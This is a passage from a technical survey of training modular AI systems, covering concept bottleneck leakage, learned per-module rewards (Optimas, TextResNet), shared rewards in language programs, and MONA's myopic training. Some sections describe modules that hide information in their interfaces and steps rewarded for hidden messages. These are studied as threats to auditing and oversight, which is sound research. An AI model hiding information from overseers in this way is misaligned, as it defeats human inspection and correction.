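Search-R1 answering for itself scored 52.7%. This evidence doesn't fully support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that training only the searcher is better than training end to end, because the two systems also had different rewards. Search-R1 learned from exact match, which gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Training s3 with exact match lowered its score with Claude 3 Haiku from 58.9% to 50.5%, a drop larger than the gap between the two systems, and left it well below what Search-R1's passages achieved.

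The result also depends on the metric. On exact match, Search-R1 scores 43.6% and s3 with the 7-billion-parameter generator scores 17.7%, because end-to-end training also taught Search-R1 to give short answers in the expected form. Jiang and colleagues found that their own measure agreed with human judgement in 96.4% of cases, while exact match agreed in only 15.8%. But if another program has to read the answer, the answer must be in the right form, and a frozen generator can't learn that form from training.

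The results suggest that the searcher kept to searching. It trained only with Qwen2.5-14B and general questions, yet it also helped the other two generators. When it could search medical texts, it averaged 76.6% on five medical datasets, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1's passages and 74.6% for ordinary retrieval. A searcher that had learned to exploit one generator's quirks would probably have done worse when the generator or subject changed.

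Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a generator good enough to use better passages. *JADE* (2026) goes further, arguing that a planner trained to direct frozen tools has a "strategic-operational mismatch", since its plans may call for work that the tools can't do well and can't adapt to. It instead trains the planner and tools together on shared weights, with a reward for the final result. Earlier sections described how this kind of training can affect roles.

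### What an auditor gets from a version-locked module

A version-locked module has weights that the developer has fixed and recorded, for example with a digital fingerprint of the file. An auditor can confirm that the module in use is the one that passed the tests, feed it a stored message and reproduce its output. If the system's behavior changes, the auditor can also rule out a change in that module's weights as the cause.

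Test results remain valid only for the kind of input that the tests covered. A module's overall failure rate is

failure rate = Σ pᵢ · eᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of inputs of type i and eᵢ is how often the module fails on them. Locking the weights fixes each eᵢ but none of the shares. Suppose a reader fails on 1% of clear passages and 20% of confusing ones. If 5% of the test passages are confusing, the overall failure rate is about 2%. If developers later retrain the retriever and 30% of its passages are confusing, the rate rises to 6.7%, although the reader has not changed at all.

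The shift can be worse when the upstream module trains against the frozen one. Training reinforces whatever messages raise the reward, and these may be of a type too rare to have appeared in the tests. Ten thousand ordinary prompts would not have included anything like the gibberish that Deng and colleagues found. An auditor therefore has to retest the frozen module on messages from each new version of the upstream module. When developers use a frozen model through an outside company's servers, as many do, the auditor also depends on that company to keep the version fixed.

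## Does supervising the interface with labels keep its meaning, and at what cost?

Freezing a module preserves what it has already learned, while labels can also teach a module its role and keep it in that role as the rest of the system trains. This intermediate supervision made the neural module networks described earlier more faithful. Researchers have studied it most closely in concept bottleneck models, which have only two modules and a human-readable interface.

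A concept bottleneck model turns an input, usually an image, into scores for named concepts and computes its answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its concept module g turns the X-ray x into ten scores for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Its answer module f turns the scores into a grade, f(g(x)). A radiologist can compare each score with the X-ray, or change a score and see how the grade changes.

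### Three ways to train the two modules

Each training example consists of an image x, labels c for its concepts and the correct answer y. Joint training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c)

The second term has the same purpose as the penalty λ(z − 1)² in the two-weight system, but it uses a human label instead of a value the designer knew in advance. Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two of the staged recipes from the previous section, independent and sequential training. Both train g only on the concept labels, but independent training trains f on the true concepts, while sequential training trains it on g's predictions.

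The weight λ sets how much the concept labels influence joint training. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, g is fit only to the concept labels and f is fit to g's outputs, as in sequential training.

### The founding comparison

Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 X-ray examples and 11,788 photographs of birds. The bird model chose among 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root-mean-square error for X-rays, on a grade from 0 to 3, and the percentage of wrong predictions for birds.

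| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| End-to-end, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | not reported | 16.2% | not reported |

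The end-to-end network without concept labels had no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover the concepts from its internal values. These classifiers did much worse than the concept modules. The network also had a layer as narrow as the concept layer, but removing this limit on width barely changed its results (0.443 and 17.3%).

On X-rays, supervising the interface did not reduce performance. Radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the interface leaves out little that matters. On birds, error was 6.8 percentage points higher with sequential training than with the end-to-end network, and 2.4 points higher with joint training.

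The gap on birds probably arises because g makes mistakes, and joint training can move them to where they do less harm or send extra information along with them. Missing information is a less likely cause, since Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that a classifier given the true attributes identified the species essentially every time.

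Concept labels can also make learning easier. On X-rays, the sequential model matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the data. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the concepts and the answer are both noisy linear functions of the input. With enough data, the excess error of independent training, divided by that of end-to-end training, is at most

(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

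where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, and noise variances of 0.1 for the concepts and 1 for the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. Concept labels therefore help most when there are few concepts and they are less noisy than the answers.

Labels can also protect against misleading patterns in the training data. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network got 62.7% of the species wrong, while the joint and independent models got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes were less correlated with the backgrounds. The researchers did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give this benefit.

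### Correcting concepts by hand

A readable interface lets a person correct a module's output before the next module uses it. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse on X-rays than models trained with the other two training methods, but it did best once all ten concepts were correct. Its answer module had learned from true concepts, while the others had learned from predicted ones, which are distributed differently. An X-ray model trained jointly with a small λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts, which suggests that its answer module relied on something other than the concepts' stated meaning.

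Correcting the jointly trained bird model was also difficult because its answer module receives raw scores, which can be any number, so no particular number means "true". To correct a score, Koh and colleagues replaced it with that concept's 95th percentile score in the training data if the concept was present, and the 5th percentile score if it was absent. When they trained a joint model whose answer module received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

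Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the results for birds are optimistic, because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

### How a correct concept can carry hidden information

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts.

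Suppose all the patients have high-grade tumours, half of the tumours have spread, and the images contain faint signs of the spread. The concept module could give "high grade" a score of 0.99 if the tumour has spread and 0.90 if it has not. Both scores round to "yes", so its concept accuracy is 100%. The answer module can then choose the right treatment for everyone by checking whether the score is above 0.95.

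This is leakage, and it can make an accurate correction harmful. For example, the module might mistakenly give a score of 0.4 to a patient with a high-grade tumour that has not spread. If a doctor corrects the score to 1, the model recommends the treatment for a cancer that has spread, because 1 is above 0.95.

The joint objective encourages this leakage because the hidden code adds very little to the concept loss. The usual concept loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.010 for a score of 0.99 and 0.105 for 0.90. The code raises the average concept loss by about 0.048 compared with giving everyone 0.99. Without the code, the answer module can do no better than assign probability 0.5 to each of two equally likely treatments, for a task loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. With the code, the task loss can approach zero, so leakage lowers the total loss whenever λ is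 below about 14.5.

Raising λ further would not rule out leakage. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.98, leakage would still lower the total loss for any λ up to about 136, as long as the answer module was sensitive enough to distinguish them. In experiments with jointly trained models, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ was above about 10, the models often learned the task poorly.

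Sequential training removes the incentive to create such a code, because the concept module never receives the outcome signal. However, the scores can still carry information about the outcome. If cancers that have spread also tend to look more aggressive, their scores will be higher anyway, and an answer module trained on these scores can learn to use the difference. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier research that found about as much leakage in sequential models as in joint ones. Independent training offers more protection because its answer module learns from labels that are exactly 0 or 1, so it never learns to use small differences between scores.

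### What hard concept values cost

Developers can also round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which would erase the difference between 0.99 and 0.90. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared these rounded, or hard, concepts with ordinary soft ones under joint training. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 65.0% with hard concepts and 70.8% with soft ones. On a set of animal pictures, the figures were 85.3% and 87.6%.

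The loss of accuracy can be much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. Their list had a concept for tops but none that separated T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even a perfect concept module would allow at most 60% accuracy. Two models with hard concepts reached 52.3% and 57.7%, while a jointly trained model with soft concepts reached 91.2%.

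The soft model's extra 31 points can only have come from information that its concepts were not supposed to carry. Replacing its scores with true concepts reduced its accuracy to about 60%. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from using hard concepts in this test is due to an incomplete interface, which leakage had concealed.

Rounding concept values doesn't guarantee on its own that the interface is free of leakage. A jointly trained concept module could still output a false value for one concept that carries information about something else, although this would show up as a concept error. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, but they define hard models as having both rounded values and independent training.

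### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect the code in the cancer example. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals. For concept i, their score for leakage about the task is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true value, y is the answer, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the cancer example, the true grade is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing about the treatment. The score reveals the treatment completely, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A second measure, ICL, applies the same idea to what one concept's score reveals about another's.

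Two models can get the same scores on standard tests and still differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with true values, the λ = 0.1 model did as well as an answer module trained on true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 model did 67 percentage points worse.

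Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had a lower correlation on all eight, and a slightly negative one on skin-lesion images. It also gave values above zero for independently trained hard models, which should have no leakage, and varied widely when the researchers repeated it on the same model.

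In the experiments, leakage had several causes besides a low λ. Incomplete lists of concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. An answer module too simple to compute the answer from the concepts increased leakage in 7 of 9, because the concept module did some of the computation instead. Scores that could be any number leaked more than probabilities did.

Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a whole vector, have even more room for extra information. According to earlier work cited by Parisini and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the concepts from such a model barely changed its accuracy on birds. This result should make an auditor suspicious, since it suggests the named concepts contribute little to the answer.

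A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, and 0.002 for an energy-based model, with one training run per model. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An auditor therefore has to check both that the interface has little leakage and that the answer depends on it.

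Another test uses concepts that should not help with the task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that improved its predictions of "male" by encoding a basketball team's name in its score for "young". The paper sorts the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer. It then trains one simple classifier on the predicted values of the least relevant concepts and another on their true values. If the first classifier does better, the predicted values contain information about the answer that the true values don't.

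### Restricting which concepts can affect an answer

Kalampalikis and colleagues developed a method called CREAM, in which a designer specifies which concepts may influence each answer and a mask removes every other connection. For instance, the class "T-shirt" may depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes". The designer can also specify which concepts exclude each other, so that their scores must add up to 1.

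CREAM has an optional side channel, a separate set of learned values for information that the concepts don't cover. Training randomly switches off the whole side channel, which encourages the model to use the concepts where it can. The table shows results on the incomplete version of FashionMNIST. Leakage is the number of percentage points by which a model without a side channel beats the 60% that true concepts allow.

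| Model | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no concepts | 92.7% | not applicable |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 91.2% | 31.2 |
| CREAM, no side channel | 57.1% | 0 |
| CREAM, with side channel | 92.4% | not applicable |

The links from concepts to answers mattered most. The model without a side channel reached 67.6% when the researchers removed the restriction on these links but kept the specified relations between concepts. It reached 90.3% when they also allowed mutually exclusive concepts to have high scores at the same time.

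The zero in the table means that accuracy did not exceed 60%, but a model at 57% could still use some leaked information. The mask also doesn't prevent a concept module from encoding the difference between a T-shirt and a pullover in the exact score for "tops", since both classes can depend on that score. The experiments show only that training did not produce a useful encoding of this kind.

The side channel recovered almost all the performance without forcing the extra information into the concept scores. Its values varied widely for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't separate, but hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can separate. An auditor can't interpret the side channel, but can switch it off and measure how much the system depends on it. On the bird photographs, where true concepts are sufficient, CREAM with a side channel scored 72.9%, compared with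 73.8% for a standard concept bottleneck and 74.9% for the end-to-end network.

### Limiting the information in each score

A concept loss trains each score to encode its concept but does not penalize it for encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the word "bottleneck" is misleading, because a single score could in the worst case encode the whole image.

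The remedy adds a third term to the loss, weighted by γ. For a yes-or-no concept, this term pulls the score toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image shows. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes small differences between scores unreliable. In the cancer example, all high-grade tumours would get nearly the same score, so the scores could encode little else about them.

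To test the method, the researchers left some facts about each picture off the list of concepts. They measured how much the scores revealed about these facts beyond what the true concepts revealed, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the omitted facts. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Birds leakage | Birds accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
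|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty eliminated the measured leakage, but accuracy fell by 75 points. Two models with hard concepts had about the same accuracy, 24.2%, which suggests that a model can't do much better using the concepts alone. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a fall is not a fault, because it shows how much the standard model relied on information outside its concepts. The fall gives a developer reason to improve the list of concepts before using the model.

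The penalty worked less well on natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strong version removed only about a twentieth of the leakage, while accuracy fell by 3.3 points. On Shapes3D, a weak penalty cut leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with 30% under the strong penalty. A small amount of leakage can therefore be enough to determine the answer.

Correcting concepts by hand worked best with weak and medium penalties. Standard concept bottleneck models sometimes made more errors after the researchers corrected several concepts. On the bird photographs, even the strongest penalty lowered concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

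Galliamov and colleagues use a different penalty, which limits the total information the concept scores contain about the image. With joint training and soft concepts, accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01. The accuracy gain is plausible, because the true attributes are enough to identify the species and a penalty can prevent overfitting. The evidence that leakage fell is weaker, because Parisini and colleagues found the Oracle Impurity Score unreliable.

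Their claim of consistent improvement is also too strong. On the animal pictures, the penalty lowered accuracy in several comparisons, for instance from 83.6% to 82.3% for one version of an independently trained hard model. It also penalizes all information about the image equally, including information about the concept itself. Almudévar and colleagues penalize only information beyond the concept, which fits the definition of leakage more closely.

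### When correcting some concepts makes the answer worse

A person who supervises a model with a hundred concepts will usually correct only a few of them. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting only some concepts can do harm even if correcting all of them would help.

This could happen when errors cancel each other. Suppose an answer module adds two concept scores whose true values are 1 and 0, but the concept module outputs 0 and 1. The sum is still correct. Correcting only the first score changes the sum to 2, and correcting the second as well returns it to 1. This example involves no leakage, but leaked information can create similar dependencies that are harder to notice.

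Researchers disagree about whether some leakage is benign. Verghese and colleagues prove that two conditions are not enough to make it harmless, contrary to an argument they describe from earlier in 2026. The first condition is that the side channel contains everything in the image that helps with the answer and that the concepts leave out. The second is that the information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. For any specified amount of harm, Verghese and colleagues can construct a case in which the second condition holds exactly, the first holds as closely as one likes, and correcting a concept raises the average loss by more than that amount. The answer module uses the score and the side channel together, so changing one while the other stays fixed can move an error instead of removing it.

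The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the list of concepts was incomplete. Training a model to do well after someone corrects all its concepts reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. They therefore added a penalty for any increase in task loss as corrections accumulate. They report that the two objectives together substantially reduced harm from partial correction without lowering task or concept accuracy.

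The concept loss trains each score to match its label. The new penalty also uses the labels, but to train the answer module to respond sensibly when the scores match them. A developer who expects people to correct the interface has reason to use both.

### Self-driving systems with supervised stages

Self-driving systems apply the same idea to longer chains of modules. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) introduced UniAD, an influential research system whose modules track road users, map the road, forecast how others will move and which areas they will occupy, and plan the car's path. Each stage has its own labels and loss, and the planning loss can also update the earlier stages. In ablations on recorded drives, the planned paths led to the fewest collisions when the planner could use both kinds of forecast. Supervising the stages can therefore improve performance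 on the final task as well as make the system easier to inspect.

UniAD's modules exchange mostly learned vectors, and the readable boxes, lanes and forecasts are outputs computed from those vectors, so UniAD is not a strict concept bottleneck. The main exception is a final step that directly uses the forecast of which areas will be occupied to move the planned path away from them.

Its structure is closer to that of the end-to-end network in the last row of Koh and colleagues' table, which predicts concepts as a side task. That network had the lowest error on birds, but changing one of its predicted concepts would not change its answer. Similarly, drawing a pedestrian in the right place doesn't prove that a driving system's planner used the pedestrian's position.

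Waymo says its system outputs both learned embeddings and structured descriptions. This is the company's own account, not an independent test. How much an auditor can learn from the structured descriptions depends on whether the planner's decisions follow from them or from information that only the embeddings contain.

Developers could test this by adapting methods developed for concept bottlenecks. They could remove the embeddings, much as CREAM lets developers switch off its side channel, and measure how much worse the car drives with the structured descriptions alone. They could also move a pedestrian in the structured description and check whether the planned path changes accordingly.

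The answer also affects the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye that developers can show that the accident rate is very low by testing modules separately. Counting the errors in a readable description measures that description's failure rate. If the planner relies on the embeddings, their failure rate may be different, and the calculation no longer bounds the accident risk.

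## Can each module be trained on a loss of its own?

The concept labels of the previous section give a module its own loss, but only for outputs that someone can label. A search query or a summary rarely has a single correct version, so developers need another way to score it. They can write a scoring rule from the module's stated job, such as a penalty for a summary that names a patient. This is a job loss. Or they can use a forecast loss, which comes from a model trained on final outcomes to predict, from the module's output, how well the whole system will do. Developers often use rewards instead of losses, but the distinction is the same.

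In the two-weight system, the message z should be 1 and the output b·z should be 2, so b should be 2. The job loss, (z − 1)², is lowest at z = 1 for every value of b. A perfect forecast loss equals the error the system will make, (b·z − 2)², so when b is 1 it is lowest at z = 2. The forecast loss therefore trains the upstream module to compensate for the fault in b, much as joint training does, even though no gradient crosses the boundary between the modules.

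A job loss limits the module's role, but it can't show which of several acceptable outputs would help the system most. A forecast loss can, and it also helps with credit assignment, or working out which module was responsible for a good result. Suppose a good search query leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If developers run the system once with each query, the good query does better only 45% of the time, the two tie 50% of the time, and the bad query does better 5% of the time. A forecast that averages over many runs would reliably rank the good query higher.

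Local losses can also train the layers of a single network. In greedy local training, developers attach a small classifier to each block of layers and train the block on that classifier's error, without any gradient from later blocks. If the classifier predicts the network's final label, the block learns from the correct labels without learning to compensate for later blocks' errors. It may discard information that a later block could have used. Such a loss improves the block's contribution to the final task, but it doesn't give the block a narrow function that a person could check.

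### How Optimas learns a reward for each module

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, built a method around forecast losses. Each module has a local reward function, which reads the module's input and output and returns a score. The functions share one language model, with a small separate output layer for each module. Wu and colleagues want every function to have a property they call local-global alignment. If it scores output y⁺ at least as high as output y⁻, then

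E[R given y⁺] ≥ E[R given y⁻]

where R is the final reward and E is the average over runs of the downstream modules.

To collect training data for one module, they run the system up to that module and sample two different outputs from it. They then run the downstream modules on each output and estimate the average final reward. The output with the higher estimate becomes the preferred one, y⁺. The local reward function r learns from these pairs by minimizing

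−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred output scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

After this initial training, Optimas repeats the following loop:

- It picks a module at random and improves it against its local reward. It uses reinforcement learning for weights, compares several candidates for prompts, and samples from the options for settings such as the number of passages to retrieve.
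- It tests the changed system on a small validation set and keeps the change only if the final reward rises.
- If it keeps the change, it collects a few new preference pairs and updates the local reward functions, since the same message may now lead to a different result.

The table compares Optimas with the unoptimized systems and the best competing method for each. REINFORCE trains modules directly on the final reward, LLMSelector chooses a language model for each module, and DSPy and TextGrad rewrite prompts.

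| System and measure | Unoptimized | Best competing method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2% | 21.9% (REINFORCE) | 24.2% |
| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.5% | 67.9% (LLMSelector) | 69.1% |
| Biomedical retrieval, mean reciprocal rank | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA questions, F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation, pass rate | 36.7% | 35.7% (TextGrad) | 38.9% |

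Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline. For product recommendation they seem to have used the unoptimized system as the baseline, although REINFORCE did better, and for code generation they used TextGrad, although the unoptimized system did better. With the highest competing figure in each row as the baseline, the average falls to about 10.6%. Some of the test sets are also small. In product recommendation, the gain over the unoptimized system is about three more correct predictions out of 99. In an appendix, HotpotQA runs with what appear to be the default settings reached an F1 of only 28.2, compared with 50.5 in the main results. They don't explain the difference.

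### What the learned rewards carry into a module

Optimas gives each module its own reward, but that reward is derived from the outcome signal. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ideal local reward function is a positive multiple of the expected final reward. The training data does not record whether a module's output did the module's stated job.

Optimas also proves that, under further assumptions, the loop converges to a point where no change to a single module would improve the system. The two-weight system has such points at both a = 1, b = 2 and a = 2, b = 1, but at the second the message is twice what it should be. As with the alternating training described earlier, the order and length of the modules' turns determine which point the system reaches, and Optimas picks the order at random.

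In one of the paper's examples, a local reward function learned to prefer short outputs, and the optimized prompt then included an instruction to limit output length. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the final metric, F1, which penalizes extra words in an answer. They present the example as evidence that the learned rewards are interpretable, which is fair, since a developer could discover the preference by varying an output and checking its score. The preference is harmless in a module that writes final answers, but it could lead a module that gathers evidence to omit details an auditor needs.

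The learned functions also predicted outcomes much better than a general-purpose judge. On average, they ranked 78.0% of output pairs correctly, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4o with 20 examples, which is no better than guessing. So an output that helps the system may not look better to a capable reader. Learning the reward therefore makes sense if the aim is performance, but a rising local reward is poor evidence that a module is doing its job well.

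### How TextResNet sorts written feedback

Feedback to a module can also be a written criticism. TextGrad uses a language model to criticize the final output, passes feedback backward through the modules, and uses it to rewrite their prompts. In *TextResNet*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this feedback mixes up the errors of different modules.

In one example, a system had to name a truck engine that Chevrolet also used in some of its cars. The correct answer was the Chevrolet Big Block, but the system named a small-block engine. TextGrad's feedback became vaguer as it moved upstream, and the module that chose search keywords received only an instruction to improve retrieval of "Chevrolet engine types". In other cases, feedback instructs a downstream module to make up for evidence it never received, or changes an upstream module that was working correctly.

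TextResNet keeps earlier modules' outputs available so that a reviewing language model can see what information each module had. Working backward from the last module, the reviewer checks whether each module followed its instructions and whether its input was good enough for the task. It then writes local feedback for that module, upstream feedback for the modules before it, or both. If the fault is only local, it replaces the upstream feedback with a stop marker, the text equivalent of a stop-gradient.

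The local feedback resembles a job loss, because a module that answers faithfully from a wrong passage has followed its instructions and should receive none. The upstream feedback still carries the outcome signal, since it starts from a criticism of the final answer. In the Chevrolet example, the most useful advice for the keyword module would be to search for "Big Block", which is the answer. TextResNet tries to prevent this by telling its prompt optimizer not to copy names or answers from the feedback or expand a module's scope.

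TextResNet also uses the local feedback to decide which module to change next. It counts the local criticisms each module has received since its last update, and picks a module with probability proportional to exp(ρ/τ), where ρ is the module's count and τ controls how strongly the choice favors the most criticized module. If there are two modules, one with three criticisms and the other with one, and τ is 1, it picks the first 88% of the time.

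| Benchmark | TextGrad | DSPy | TextResNet | Optimas, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, F1 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 46.2 | 50.5 |
| Code generation, pass rate | 35.7% | 33.8% | 37.9% | 38.9% |
| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 69.1% |
| Biomedical retrieval, mean reciprocal rank | 41.3 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 50.5 |

Huang and colleagues left Optimas out of their comparison because it trains reward functions and sometimes module weights, while TextResNet changes only prompts. The last column is therefore not a controlled comparison, but it is still informative because the Huang and Optimas papers use the same pipelines and report identical figures for DSPy and TextGrad.

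Separating the feedback accounts for only part of the gain on HotpotQA. Keeping earlier outputs available raised F1 from 24.9 to 32.2, and splitting the feedback into local and upstream parts raised it to 36.7. Routing the parts to different modules added one more point. Choosing which module to change produced the largest gain, from 37.7 to 46.2, though this choice depends on separate counts of local errors.

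There is better evidence that the sorting works. Huang and colleagues shuffled the first module's outputs among different questions, so that the second module received sensible text about the wrong subject. The reviewer at the last module blamed the input in 96% of cases. Four annotators also examined feedback from 50 HotpotQA training runs and judged about 85% of TextResNet's messages to be specific and correctly directed, compared with about 25% of TextGrad's. These tests measure the quality of the feedback, not whether the modules kept to their jobs after the optimizer rewrote their prompts.

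### One reward for every module in a language program

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, used no local rewards at all. They adapted GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, to programs with several modules. GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

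advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. In the main version of the new method, each group contains calls to the same module at the same point in the program, such as the second call to the query writer. Every call receives the final reward of the run it belongs to. If four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, every call in the first two gets an advantage of +1 and every call in the others gets −1, regardless of how well each module did.

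The shared reward still improved performance. Ziems and colleagues tested two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: sorting bank customers' messages, answering questions without revealing private details, and finding evidence for claims. The average score rose from 66.3 to 71.2. Automatic prompt optimization alone reached 70.0, and reinforcement learning on top of the optimized prompts reached 73.4. Reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one.

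The privacy task shows that a shared reward can include a loss for one module's own job. One module removes private information from a user's request before sending it to a more capable outside model, and another writes the final response. The reward depends on the quality of that response and on how much private information reached the outside model. The privacy part directly scores the message between the modules. Without it, the first module would have an incentive to pass on everything that might improve the response.

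The claim-checking program has no such term, because its reward depends only on whether the system retrieves the right passages. After training, the query module wrote strings of keywords instead of full questions, which suited the search engine. It was still doing its job, only in a different style. But one query also named a television host and a film that the claim had not mentioned. Those names may have come from earlier passages, or the module may have drawn on the model's own knowledge to guess part of the answer and search for it.

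The notes module changed more. Its output is called "key facts", and before training it sometimes listed statements from the claim as if they were established. In one case it recorded that a field was named after the American football player Eli Manning, which no retrieved passage had confirmed. After training, it wrote that the search results did not mention this. The new note is more accurate and helps the query module choose what to look for next. But the interface now carries the state of the search as well as facts, which nobody had specified. A person can read the change and might approve of it. Ziems and colleagues chose these examples from cases where training had helped, so they don't show how often such changes occur.

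There is still little direct evidence on whether separate rewards work better than a shared one. Ziems and colleagues did not test rewards for individual modules. In their work, grouping whole runs together scored 75.3 on claim checking, compared with 71.0 for grouping by module, but they also changed the loss and the tuning. The product recommendation system in the Optimas paper gives a closer comparison. Training on the shared final reward with REINFORCE reached 21.9%, with a spread of 2.7 points, while Optimas reached 24.2% with less than a third of the data. However, Optimas also tuned the final module's prompt, which REINFORCE did not.

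The searcher and generator trained by Park and colleagues are still the best evidence for separate rewards. The agents that stopped contributing under a shared reward are further evidence.

### Rewarding single steps

When a language model solves a problem in several steps, developers face the same choice as with a chain of modules. They can reward the final answer (outcome supervision) or score each step (process supervision). Uesato and colleagues proposed process supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's verify step by step* (2023).

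Both of these studies build on work that starts from human judgements of individual steps. If the judges assess whether a step is valid, their scores act as a job loss. To avoid the cost of human judges, many later methods explore possible continuations from a step and give it credit if they tend to succeed. These scores are forecast losses, so an invalid step would score well if it often led to the right answer, and a valid step would score badly if the model usually failed to build on it. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "process supervision" whether the training signal limits what a step may do.

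Even a job loss for every step doesn't isolate the steps if ordinary reinforcement learning then adds up their rewards. At step i, such training maximizes

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, discounts later rewards. The first step earns credit for anything that makes later steps score well, including a hidden message that helps them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing this incentive. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on

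rᵢ + approvalᵢ

In MONA, the approval for a step is an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The system can still learn plans that take many steps, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. MONA therefore uses a forecast loss in which the forecast must come from the overseer's understanding of the task rather than from observed outcomes.

### Three tests of MONA

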